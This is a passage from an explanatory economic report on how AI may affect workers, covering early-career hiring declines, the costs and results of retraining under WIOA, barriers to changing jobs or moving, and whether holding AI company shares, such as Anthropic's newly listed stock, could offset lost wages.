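The index cannot score some of the people AI may affect first, because they have no occupation. The evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

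The most exposed occupations have fewer young workers because employers hired fewer of them. Layoffs and departures fell at least as much among young workers in these occupations as among those in the least exposed. So the young people who would otherwise hold these jobs are mostly not displaced workers, and an index of how well people recover from displacement is mostly irrelevant to them.

It is still unsettled whether AI is the cause. In a related comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap for young workers shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 once they account for how many people in each occupation went to college. They also find some divergence before ChatGPT, and present their results as descriptive, not causal. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, look for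 the same pattern in public data. In employer records, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent relative to other industries and to older workers. Similar gaps of about 15 and 18 percent opened after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, long before generative AI. In a household survey, the recent gap is about 12 percent, but it almost disappears when Meng and Chen give every occupation and state equal weight.

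In those recessions, employment in exposed jobs fell for older workers too, but this time it seems to have held up. Results from other countries also conflict. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a decline among young workers in exposed jobs in Sweden, while Danish research that Meng and Chen cite finds no early-career decline linked to firms adopting AI.

If the gap is real, it reverses the pattern in Papanikolaou's study, in which new entrants gained from technologies that reduced existing workers' pay. Software developers have high adaptive capacity on the index because those already in the job have savings and useful skills. A graduate who cannot get a first job as a developer has neither the salary nor the experience. If an occupation stops recruiting, its workforce ages and its capacity score falls, but the score does not count the people it turned away.

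Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that the evidence on young workers is mixed. They cite research showing that people who graduate in a recession can earn less for years afterwards, and they tried a version of their index that includes the share of workers under 25. Their main version, however, penalises only older workforces. Young people who have never had a job also have less public support, because American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent earnings. A graduate who has spent a year applying for jobs usually cannot claim it.

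## Can workers retrain or move before their jobs go?

Secretaries who expect to lose their jobs to software and graduates who cannot find a first job often hear that they should learn something else or move to where the jobs are. Doing either takes months and costs money up front. In the United States, most public help with retraining comes only after a layoff, when workers have already lost their pay.

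### What a course costs

Workers who retrain often lose more in pay than they spend on tuition. The main federal law on adult training, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014, funds job centres, careers advice and training vouchers. About 200,000 people a year receive vouchers, at a total cost of about $500 million, or $2,500 each, according to Jacobs and Canedy's *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026). The household in the earlier examples takes home $4,200 a month, so if its only earner left work for a six-month full-time course, it would lose $25,200, about ten times the value of the voucher. Evening classes avoid that loss but take longer, and a single parent needs childcare to attend them. Voucher holders must also choose among more than 75,000 programmes without comparable figures on how well each one works.

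A family with no savings may be unable to accept even a free course while its earner still has a job, as Julian Jacobs argued in an earlier article, *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (2025). Training is cheaper after a layoff because there is no wage left to give up. WIOA's rules also make training easier to get at that point. One main branch gives priority to people on low incomes or public benefits, and the other serves people who have lost a job or received notice. Jacobs and Canedy count more than 23 million periods of participation between 2017 and 2023. The person was unemployed at the start of 84 percent of them and working under notice at the start of fewer than 1 percent. An office clerk on a steady salary who wants to retrain before a layoff will usually have to pay for it.

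Workers who retrain also risk learning the wrong skills. Someone who took a web development course in 2021 entered an occupation that is now in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. Jacobs reports that workers very often retrain from one automatable occupation into another, and that course providers struggle to predict which skills employers will want even a few years ahead.

Employers' own training avoids most of these costs, since staff keep their pay while they learn. In a New York Fed survey, many firms that adopted AI retrained their workers to use it instead of laying them off, according to Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025). But an employer has good reason to teach a payroll clerk new payroll software and very little reason to teach them nursing, because the clerk would then leave. This training is therefore more useful to people whose jobs are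 changing than to people who need to move out of a disappearing job. It also does nothing for the unemployed or for graduates who haven't been hired.

### Two studies of the same programme

Two groups of economists have recently used WIOA's records to ask whether training protects people from automation, and they reach quite different conclusions.

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who took funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who got only help with their job search. Before 2020, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI went on to earn about $1,000 more a quarter than the comparison group. By 2022–2024, the gap was about $3,000. Hyman and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI.

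The paper has changed a good deal since it first came out. The August 2025 version covered 1.6 million periods of training up to 2023 and gave a single average gain for exposed workers of $1,470 a quarter in 2010 dollars. Trainees aiming for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less. The gains came mostly from the most recent years, which the paper attributed to employers being short of applicants and taking training certificates more seriously. A later version, with 1.9 million periods of training and another year of data, put the gain at $900 before 2020 and $2,900 by 2022–2024. The current version puts these figures at $1,000 and $3,000.

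If a shortage of applicants produced the gains, people who train now would probably gain less, because few firms are hiring in late 2026. But if the gains came from leaving exposed work, they are more likely to last. Grouping 2022 with 2024 makes it hard to tell which explanation is right, because hiring had slowed a lot by the end of that period.

Jacobs and Canedy are much less encouraging. They score each participant from −1 to 1, where 0 means no change. Half of the score is the change in wages, and the other half is the change in how routine the person's work is, split equally between mental and manual tasks. The median score is 0.01. About 27 percent of participants went back to the occupation they had left, and 45 percent to the same industry. Most of the improvement came from pay, and Jacobs and Canedy suspect much of it would have happened anyway. People often sign up for training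 after an unusually bad spell, so their earnings tend to recover even if the training doesn't help.

Some of the disagreement comes from who is in the data. Only about 4.5 percent of Jacobs and Canedy's participants got formal training, and the rest got lighter help such as job matching and careers advice. The finding that so many people went back to their old line of work therefore mostly applies to people who never took a course. Among those who did take one, 76 percent earned more afterwards. The share who moved to less routine work was 39 percent for mental tasks and 29 percent for manual ones, compared with 22 percent among people without training. Jacobs and Canedy call this a slight increase, which seems to understate the change for mental tasks, although the average shift was very small.

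The two papers also measure different threats. Jacobs and Canedy use routine task intensity, which is high for jobs that consist of following set procedures, the kind of work computers took over in earlier decades. Hyman and colleagues use exposure to AI, which is also high for a lot of non-routine office work. A call-centre worker who moves to a packing line becomes less exposed to AI but does more routine manual work, so the move is an improvement only on Hyman and colleagues' measure. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that a worker could score well on their measure while becoming more exposed to AI. They chose it because they wanted to study the automation that actually happened between 2017 and 2023.

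The findings also appear to conflict on dates. The share of participants with a positive score fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023, which is when Hyman and colleagues find the largest gains. Both findings can be right, because Hyman and colleagues measure the gap between trained and untrained workers, which widens if the untrained workers do worse. That is probably not the full explanation, since in the first version of their paper the trainees' own earnings after the course were also higher in recent years.

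Both studies could use only a small share of their records. States do not have to report participants' occupations, and many do not. The first version of Hyman and colleagues' paper matched 108,215 of its 1.6 million periods of training, and Jacobs and Canedy could score only about 1 percent of their records, roughly 230,000.

### How long the gains take to pay for the course

Neither paper includes the pay that people give up while they train. The trainees in Hyman and colleagues' first version had been earning around $40,000 a year, so six months out of work would cost someone like them $20,000. Recovering that would take five years with a gain of $1,000 a quarter, about three years and five months with $1,470, and 20 months with $3,000. Someone already unemployed would lose less, because they would not otherwise have earned six months of full pay. The new skill has to keep its value until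 the lost pay is recovered. Someone who finished a course in mid-2027 and gained $1,470 a quarter would break even towards the end of 2030, around the time Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field.

Older workers have fewer years to earn back the cost of retraining, and they also benefit from it less often. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 65 percent of participants in their early twenties had a positive outcome, compared with 47 percent of those in their early sixties.

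The figure of $3,000 a quarter may be too high for a typical displaced worker. Caseworkers decide who gets training, which Hyman and colleagues regard as an advantage because it makes selection partly random. But caseworkers may well choose the applicants most likely to finish, who would do better than their matches even if the course taught them nothing. The matched pairs had similar earnings before training, which is reassuring, but they could still have differed in determination, which payroll records don't measure.

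Randomised trials deal with this problem, and they have found smaller benefits. Jacobs describes a national trial of an earlier programme, run from 1987 to 1992, in which participants saw no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. In a trial of WIOA's immediate predecessor, intensive one-to-one counselling raised employment and earnings, but training did not within 30 months of enrolment. Both trials were of older programmes, and 30 months is a short time to judge a course that might take three years to pay for itself.

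The results may not carry over to well-paid office workers either. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette that the people in the study were mostly lower-income displaced workers. A course that turns a cashier into a licensed nurse can raise pay a lot, but a financial analyst who lost a $120,000 job would probably not find a course that did the same.

Training that involves an employer from the start has the best record. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 71 percent of registered apprentices and 71 percent of people on courses designed for a particular employer had a positive outcome, compared with 59 percent of people in ordinary occupational courses and 58 percent of people with no training. Apprentices already have a job and a wage, which explains some of the difference. But fewer than 13,000 of the more than 23 million records were for apprentices.

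After training, the most common occupation was driving heavy trucks (16.1 percent of the total), followed by registered nursing (5.2 percent). Language models cannot do either job, though self-driving trucks may eventually do the first.

### What happens to people in shrinking occupations

Most people who change occupation do so without a government course, and their experience gives some idea of how hard it is. Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, studied Americans in occupations highly exposed to AI between 2018 and 2024. They used the government's ten-year projections to sort those occupations into growing, stable and declining, and found that people who left a declining occupation were 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining one than a growing one.

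That number is a ratio of two odds ratios, which compare people leaving declining occupations with people leaving stable ones and adjust for the number of jobs in each destination. People leaving declining occupations have 2.44 times the odds of entering another declining occupation and 0.47 times the odds of entering a growing one, and 2.44 ÷ 0.47 is about 5.2. The plain percentages are much closer together. About 38 percent of those who left a declining occupation went into another, and the paper's shares of each kind of move imply that about 28 percent went into a growing one.

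Workers who left a declining occupation were more likely to move up if they reached a growing one. Song and colleagues count a move as upward if the new occupation's median pay is at least 5 percent higher. They estimate that 43 percent of moves from declining to growing occupations were upward, compared with 30 percent of moves from one declining occupation to another. These are medians for whole occupations, so they don't show what the movers themselves earned.

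Studies that follow individual workers' earnings find a modest average loss. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) tracked more than 2.4 million workers from 2000 to 2020. Those who began in an occupation that later shrank by at least 25 percent earned about 5 percent less over that period than comparable workers, although they worked slightly more quarters. The same economists found a 4.7 percent loss between 2007 and 2024 in *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway* (2026).

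This is not very reassuring. An occupation that loses a quarter of its jobs over 20 years shrinks by about 1.4 percent a year, which employers can manage through retirements and slower hiring, without many layoffs. If AI removed the same jobs in four or five years, employers would have to dismiss people.

Past automation may also have made it harder for workers to move up. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the chance of moving into a better-paid occupation has fallen sharply since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. It also finds that people whose expected lifetime earnings fall go on to pursue less education, whereas retraining would require them to study more.

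### The job trap

People could prepare for AI by moving to a safer employer or a better-paid job while they still have a choice, but those with no savings change jobs less often. *Wealth Inequality and Labor Mobility* (Pellegrini, 2025) uses a US household survey covering 1996 to 2006 to compare workers with similar skills, jobs and careers. In the latest version, those with some savings in cash or shares were 35 percent more likely to change jobs than those with none. The gap was widest among people who earned less than others doing similar work, and so had the most to gain from a change.

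This is because a new job is riskier than an old one. Employers learn which workers suit them and let some of the others go, so the chance of being dismissed falls the longer someone stays. Changing employers starts the process again. Workers can take that risk if they have savings, but otherwise they might have nothing to live on if they lost the new job.

Pellegrini builds a model around this trade-off and calculates how much extra pay people would need before they would move:

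job security premium = (lowest wage they would accept elsewhere − current wage) ÷ current wage

For a worker with typical pay and time in the job, the premium needed to change jobs is about 24 percent with no savings and 10 percent with $2,000 to $3,000. On a salary of $3,000 a month, the worker with no savings would turn down any offer below $3,720, while the other would accept $3,300. If both were offered $3,500, the worker with savings would move and the other would stay in the lower-paid job. The survey data roughly fit this pattern. People with no savings who changed jobs got average raises of more than 30 percent, compared with about 20 percent for those who had around $3,000.

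A few thousand dollars is a strikingly small sum, far less than a three-month emergency fund. But the figure comes from a model, and some of the gap in job changes may have nothing to do with risk, because people who manage to save may also be better at finding jobs. Pellegrini estimates that caution about risk accounts for nearly 60 percent of the gap. Caratelli (2024), in *Labor Market Recoveries Across the Wealth Distribution*, also finds that this kind of caution matters. It explains up to half of the earnings gap that opened between poorer and richer workers after the 2007–09 recession, and it became much weaker in the pandemic, when the government was sending people money.

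If Pellegrini's model is right, unemployment benefits help even people who never claim them, because workers who know that benefits would last longer can afford to take riskier, better-paid jobs. In the simulations, making benefits last six months longer raises the rate of job changes by more than half a percentage point among low-paid workers with no savings and hardly changes it for anyone else. The latest version of the paper concludes that the best policy would pay benefits for two years.

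Komatsu (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Wealth, Search, and the Job Ladder*. The model assumes that fear of losing a job makes people look harder for a better one, so more generous benefits make poorer workers in unproductive firms search less. Whether longer benefits would help people leave bad jobs or encourage them to stay depends on which effect is stronger, and neither paper tests that by observing what workers did when a government changed the rules. Caratelli's pandemic evidence favours Pellegrini, though the labour market was unusual in many other ways at the time.

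### Why most people stay where they are

Only about 3 percent of Americans moved to another state in 2024, though pay and unemployment differ widely across the country. *New Developments in Understanding Why People Don't Move* (Ransom, 2026) sets out three explanations.

One explanation for why so few workers move is that moving costs too much. Economists who estimate the cost from how rarely people move get very large figures, the best known being $312,000 for the average person. That is far more than people spend on a move, so the figure must include much besides money.

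The second is that people consider only a few places, because they hear about jobs in only some cities. When economists allow for this, their estimates of the moving cost fall by about 90%.

The explanation that best fits the data is that people have lasting reasons to prefer where they live, such as a job they like or family nearby. When Ransom and two colleagues surveyed Americans, about 47 percent called themselves rooted, 42 percent said they were open to moving, and 11 percent said they were stuck, meaning they wanted to leave but could not. On average, rooted people would have needed about $155,000 to move, and the other two groups less than $27,000.

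Each explanation suggests a different kind of help. A one-off grant should be enough if money is the obstacle, but job-matching across regions would do more if workers lack information. Neither would make much difference to people rooted where they live, unless the new place could offer ties of its own. Tulsa Remote, which pays remote workers $10,000 to move to the Oklahoma city, tries to address all three obstacles by also offering help finding a home, shared offices and a group of fellow newcomers. Ransom credits its success to the combination. But it recruits people who bring a job with them, so it provides little evidence about what would help someone who has just lost one.

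Workers move for jobs most readily in their twenties and early thirties, according to Brookings' *Should I stay or should I go?* (2025). It finds that new arrivals account for about 60 percent of job growth within five years of a rise in local demand for labour. *Wealth and the Geography of Job Ladders*, by Zanella Cavallero, estimates that lack of cash and credit cuts the share of low-wealth workers in the most productive cities by about 30 percent. Pay is higher in those cities, but so is the cost of living there while out of work.

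### What two months' pay did in Austria

The best evidence on whether cash helps people move comes from an old Austrian law. For jobs that began between 1981 and 2002, private employers had to give two months' pay to anyone they laid off after at least 36 months of service. Someone laid off after 35 months got nothing. *Mitigating Mobility Frictions* (Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer, 2026) compares people on either side of the 36-month cutoff, who were otherwise much alike, using data on 533,918 lost jobs.

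Workers who received the money found their next job further away. Estimates of the increase range from 6.4 to 10.3 percent, depending on whether the measure is distance or working in a different province, and on whether it starts from the worker's home or old workplace. The effect was strongest for low-skilled workers and for women, who were less likely to move in the first place, and larger where unemployment was high.

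The effect was small in absolute terms. About 26 percent of people in the sample took their next job in a different province, and receiving two months' pay raised that share by about two percentage points. The study records where the jobs were, so it will count some people who commuted instead of moving house.

Employers trying to avoid the payment probably did not cause the spike in departures just before 36 months. Similar spikes appeared at two and four years, and the spikes vanished when Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer removed contracts that had run for an exact number of years. They also found no effects at two and four years, when the amount owed did not change.

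Cash can also delay people's return to work. An earlier study of the same rule, Card, Chetty and Weber's *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior*, found that the payment cut the rate at which people found work by 8 to 12 percent, with little or no gain in the quality of the jobs they eventually took. In Norway, severance worth 1.2 months' pay reduced the share of people back in work after a year by seven percentage points, according to Basten, Fagereng and Telle's *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search* (2012). The effect was smaller for wealthier people, which suggests that, without severance, less wealthy people rush back to work because they are short of money. Together, the Austrian studies show that people used the money to search for longer and over a wider area.

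### What grants can pay for

A training grant covers the fee, which is enough help for someone who can live on savings or a partner's income. It does little for a family that needs the worker's wage, unless it comes with income support during the course. Brookings lists a "right to retraining" among the policies now emerging in US states. Its value to a clerk with no savings would depend on whether it covers wages as well as tuition, and whether the clerk can claim it before being laid off.

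Training also cannot create the jobs it prepares people for. If 100 trained people apply for 40 nursing posts, 60 will not get one. Jacobs notes that the evidence on privately run programmes tied to particular industries is very positive, but that these programmes may only change who gets the good jobs.

Unlike training grants, relocation grants can backfire by drawing people away from looking for work nearby. *The Intended and Unintended Effects of Promoting Labor Market Mobility* (Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt, 2022) compares unemployed people on either side of the boundaries between German employment offices, some of which promoted moving subsidies much more than their neighbours did. Where offices pushed the subsidies, people applied for more distant jobs, as intended, but they put less effort into looking nearby and fewer of them found work. According to IZA, which published the study,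 the researchers advise offering such schemes only to people who are willing and able to take a job far away, and giving them better information about distant places.

Grants for moving make most sense when one region is losing jobs and another is gaining them, but the clerks and secretaries most at risk from language models are spread fairly evenly across the country. A laid-off secretary who moved from Ohio to a big city like Houston, Texas, would find more employers but would also compete with many more laid-off secretaries.

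## Can owning capital protect people whose wages AI threatens?

Retraining and moving help only if some other job still pays well. If AI lowered wages nearly everywhere, a worker's main hedge would be shares, which would tend to gain value as more income went to the owners of capital. Whether that gain makes up for the lost wages depends mostly on how much the worker already owns.

### How far shares would have to rise

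Suppose an investor can spend 4 percent of a portfolio's value each year. A worker earns $60,000 and has $10,000 in shares, which provide $400 a year. AI then halves the wage. To be as well off as before, the worker needs $30,400 a year from the shares, so the holding has to grow to $760,000, or 76-fold. Another worker earns $200,000 and has $1 million in shares, which provide $40,000. This worker loses $100,000 in wages, needs $140,000 a year from the shares, and gets it if the holding grows to $3.5 million, or 3.5-fold. The general rule is:

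growth needed = 1 + lost wage ÷ (0.04 × value of the shares)

| Yearly pay | Pay lost | Shares held | Growth needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | 76-fold |
| $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | 26-fold |
| $60,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | 8.5-fold |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 3.5-fold |

More than four in ten American families own no shares, and so have nothing to multiply.

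Even a 3.5-fold increase is a lot to expect. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek, Jones and colleagues modelled, capital income rises about 1.8-fold, from 40 to about 73 percent of the economy's original output. If all of that increase went to existing shareholders, the worker with $10,000 would get about $330 more a year, which is 1 percent of the lost wage. The worker with $1 million would get about $33,000 more, a third of the lost wage. Neither is well protected, although the richer one has substantial savings to live on.

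In a much faster boom, the holding might eventually catch up. Maresca assumes that productivity grows by 30 percent a year after transformative AI arrives. Shares that grew at that pace would take less than five years to grow 3.5-fold and about 16.5 years to grow 76-fold. The poorer worker would have to live on half pay all that time without selling any shares. At 5 percent a year, those increases would take 26 and 89 years.

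The growth also has to come from profits. If share prices double only because investors will pay more for the same profits, the company has no more money to pay out than before, and an owner who keeps withdrawing 4 percent of the higher value will probably deplete the holding.

### What investors would pay for the hedge

If many investors want protection from AI, they will bid up the price of the shares that provide it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) estimates by how much. The paper uses "AI singularity" to mean a sudden jump in AI's productivity that takes income away from the typical investor. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents produced nearly all of the paper from them.

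In the model, a typical household consumes a share α of everything the economy provides for consumption, and the owners of private AI capital consume the rest. Each year there is a small chance of a singularity. If it comes, total consumption jumps by a fraction η, but the household's share falls from α to φα. The displacement parameter φ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a worse loss. The household's consumption is therefore multiplied by:

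φ × (1 + η)

Chen sets both φ and η at 0.5, which gives 0.75. If the household started with 70 out of every 100, it would end with 52.5 out of 150, a quarter less than before even though the economy had grown by half. The owners would go from 30 to 97.5.

Households can buy shares in AI companies or in all other listed companies. AI companies pay a fraction θ of total consumption as dividends, initially 15 percent, and the other companies pay the rest. A singularity increases total consumption and raises θ to 32 percent, so AI dividends rise to 3.2 times their initial level while other dividends grow by only 20 percent.

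An asset that pays more when its owner becomes poorer is worth more than one that pays the same amount at random. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to a household whose consumption has fallen by a quarter. Investors therefore bid up AI shares. In the model, when the chance of a singularity is 0.5 percent a year, AI shares cost 15.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares cost 11.1 times theirs. At 1 percent a year, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3, which makes AI shares about twice as expensive relative to dividends. The gap narrows if some singularities would kill everyone, because no one would be left to benefit from the dividends.

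This makes the hedge expensive, and more so when more people think they need it. At a 1 percent chance of a singularity, $10,000 buys about $377 a year in AI dividends or $752 in other dividends, so a household that chooses AI shares gives up $375 a year until a singularity comes. Afterward, the AI shares pay about $1,208 a year and the others $902, only about a third more, because the buyer paid for most of the advantage up front. Actual dividends are much lower than these, so the comparison between the two kinds of shares is more useful than the amounts.

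The high share prices of AI companies don't show that investors are hedging. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. That fits the model, but it could also happen if investors simply expected technology companies to earn a lot. The paper acknowledges that some of the difference reflects growth in earnings.

### Why the hedge is partial

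The household in Chen's model cannot buy founders' stakes, shares in companies not yet listed, or any part of companies that do not exist yet. These assets gain most from the household's loss. If it could buy them, the loss would disappear (φ would in effect rise to 1), and so would most of the premium on AI shares. Chen takes this idea from an older theory by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, in which much of the gain from new technology goes to innovators who have not yet entered the economy, and nobody can buy a stake in them beforehand.

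Chen fixes φ in advance, so the model gives the price of the hedge but doesn't show how well a particular portfolio would protect its owner. For a rough idea, suppose the two workers in the earlier example held only AI shares that initially paid 4 percent, and the dividends grew 3.2-fold. The worker with $1 million would receive $88,000 more a year, which would replace most of the $100,000 in lost wages. The worker with $10,000 would receive $880 more and would still be $29,000 short. So a well-off household could hedge much of its wage loss in this fairly mild singularity with listed shares alone, if it was willing to put everything into AI companies.

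An unhedged household might reasonably prefer to stop AI. In an extension of the model, the singularity is more likely to help the household than to hurt it, but a very cautious household still pays to block it unless it can buy private AI capital. Chen warns in the preface that this proposition is incorrect as written and holds only if the model leaves out the risk of extinction.

### What the listings of AI companies change

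At the start of 2026, ordinary investors could buy shares in Google's parent company but not directly in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised. OpenAI should list in 2027, according to Parekh's blog post *AI* (2026).

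Listing lets households buy some of the private capital in Chen's model, though so far only a small part of it. Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, which valued the company at $1.58 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). That implies about 13 billion shares in total, so the offering covered about 7.5 percent of the company. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). At the offering price, that is at most $16 billion, or about $120 for each American household.

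Many people will get a stake through their retirement funds without choosing to. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December under a new rule that requires only 15 days of trading, and funds that track the index will have to buy it. JPMorgan expects them to buy more than $12 billion of its stock, according to Parekh. Funds that track the S&P 500 can't own Anthropic before late 2027 because that index requires newly listed companies to wait a year (FitzGerald 2026, *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*).

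Early investors have already had the largest gains. For $10,000 of Anthropic shares bought at the 3 December price to grow 76-fold, the company would have to be worth $120 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. People who invested when it was worth a few billion dollars have already had a gain of that size. The next company to grow that much is probably still private or not yet founded, and most savers won't be able to buy into it either.

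More trading could also lower the price of AI shares. Anthropic's employees and early investors can sell up to 303 million shares from 15 December, and more over the following year. If AI shares cost more partly because there are few ways to hedge, as in Chen's model, each new listing should reduce that premium. This would make the hedge cheaper for new buyers at the expense of existing shareholders.

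### How the hedge can fail

The market can fall before wages do. In November 2026, AI shares had a very bad week that raised worries about the wider economy, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). Bomey's *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (2026) describes how they kept falling the next week, although the economy looked strong. Scripps News' *AI rout drags Wall Street lower as S&P 500 slumps* (2026) reports that the sell-off dragged the rest of the market down too. Anthropic's shares fell to a low of $81.91 on 24 November and closed at $121.04 nine days later.

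Someone with a steady salary could ignore those nine days. But suppose a worker has $100,000 in AI shares that fall by half, then loses a job and sells $30,000 worth to live on. If the shares later rose sixfold, the remaining $20,000 would be worth $120,000, compared with $300,000 if the worker hadn't sold any. Goldman Sachs found that companies save automation layoffs for downturns, which makes this more likely because shares would already be low. A household that wants shares as a hedge against a lasting fall in wages therefore needs cash first, to avoid selling them in a slump.

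The gains may also go to companies the worker doesn't own. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that computers failed to enrich IBM and the internet failed to enrich Yahoo. He thinks the chip designer Nvidia is a good bet for the early stages, but expects AI to take over chip design eventually, because that is intellectual work. After that, factories and other physical assets would be worth more. If AI companies compete hard on price, much of the gain could go to their customers.

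Alexander recommends index funds because the possible gains are too large to risk missing by trying to be clever. If one of ten companies grows 20-fold and the other nine go bankrupt, an investor with equal amounts in all ten doubles their money, while an investor who picks just one has a nine in ten chance of losing everything. Diversifying is much safer, but it makes a 76-fold gain almost impossible.

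Some common holdings can lose value just when AI threatens their owners' wages. An Indian software worker with savings in Indian outsourcing companies could lose both job and savings if foreign customers switched to AI. Employees who hold a lot of their own employer's shares face a similar risk, as do homeowners in towns that depend on office jobs. Alexander expects land on Earth to gain value in the very long run because nobody can make more of it, but this is little help to someone who needs to sell a particular house in a particular year.

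Governments could also tax the gains. A 50 percent tax on all income from capital would double the growth each worker needed, to 152-fold for one and sevenfold for the other, if they pay no such tax today. But the worker with $10,000 would probably gain more from the tax than they lost. In one of Chen's examples, the economy grows tenfold while the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so the household consumes half as much as before. A 30 percent tax on the consumption of AI owners, with more than a quarter of the proceeds wasted, would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level. In the same example, $10,000 in AI shares that had paid $400 a year would pay about $8,500. Taxation is therefore a serious risk to people relying on a large portfolio, but it would mostly help people with a small one if the government pays the money out.

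### What happens if everyone saves

The examples so far assume that one worker's saving does not affect anyone else. In Maresca's model, where households race to build up capital before AI takes over all paid work, a formula divides the AI labour among them:

household's share = (k ÷ K)^λ ÷ average of (k ÷ K)^λ across all households

Here k is the household's capital on the day AI arrives, K is the average household's capital, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour, as if the government had given each one an AI worker to replace its own labour. If λ is 1, households get AI labour in proportion to their wealth. If λ is above 1, rich households get more than a proportional share. Maresca thinks λ could be well above 1, since the wealthiest may end up controlling most AI systems.

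If there are only two households and one has three times the wealth of the other, the richer one gets 3^λ ÷ (3^λ + 1) of the AI labour, as the table shows. The last two columns give one-year interest rates at the start of the model under two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. One is from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and the other is from the forecasting site Metaculus, which put more weight on the next few years.

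| λ | Richer household | Poorer household | Interest rate (Cotra) | Interest rate (Metaculus) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% | 10.87% | 18.51% |

With λ at 1, interest rates are between about 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent when wealth does not affect claims on AI labour. They rise because capital gives its owner a bigger claim on AI labour later as well as the usual return, while a loan gives the lender only interest, so borrowers have to offer more. Raising λ further has little effect on interest rates, but it greatly affects the poorer household in the two-household example.

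Households in the model at first save around 80 percent of everything the economy produces, which Maresca calls "admittedly extreme". If λ is 0, they instead run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later and want to enjoy some of that wealth now. Expecting transformative AI therefore makes saving sensible only if a household also expects its wealth to affect how much it gets.

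Interest rates have not risen to anything like 10 percent. Few people seem to be saving the way the model describes. Maresca notes that forecasters who follow AI closely probably have very different expectations from the average household.

### Does everyone's saving cancel out?

Maresca calls the race a form of prisoner's dilemma. Each person does best by saving more, but when everyone does so, nobody's share changes and everyone is worse off.

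This depends on every household being the same. Maresca starts them all with equal wealth and beliefs, so they make identical decisions and stay equal. The simplification makes the model solvable, and the interest rates may not depend on it much. But a model with no rich or poor households can't show whether a race to save would widen the gap between them. Maresca leaves that question to future work.

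The two households from the earlier examples save $200 and $3,000 a month. If each starts with three months of expenses in capital, $12,000 and $27,000, and transformative AI arrives three years later, they would then have $19,200 and $135,000, ignoring investment returns. With λ at 1, the poorer household's share of the AI labour would fall from 31 percent to 12 percent, although it saved all it could. With λ at 2, it would fall from 16 percent to 2 percent. Saving leaves shares unchanged only if every household's wealth grows in the same proportion. Otherwise, households whose wealth grows faster gain share from the rest, who would lose even more by not saving.

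A separate objection is that the model fixes the amount of AI labour and the date AI arrives, regardless of how much people save. More capital does raise output in the model, but fairly slowly (doubling it adds 28 percent). In reality, savings pay for data centres and chips, so a society that saved more would have more AI systems at work, and probably sooner. Suppose ten households each put in $10,000 and the money built computing capacity that earned 10 percent a year. Each would receive $1,000 a year however much the others had saved, so no household would gain at another's expense.

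The strength of the objection depends on whether people buy new or existing shares. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in its offering, so it received roughly $79 billion before fees, which it can spend on computing. Someone who buys the same shares on the stock exchange a week later pays another investor, so the purchase doesn't directly fund a data centre. Most households buy shares in the second way, which is closer to Maresca's race for a fixed prize, although higher share prices make it cheaper for companies to raise money later.

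If saving does speed up AI, the household saving $200 a month would have a larger economy to share in but fewer months to save before transformative AI arrived.

### Would early owners stay ahead for good?

A household's wealth when AI arrives may decide its income afterwards. A blogger called Rudolf argued in the essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* that this effect could last indefinitely.

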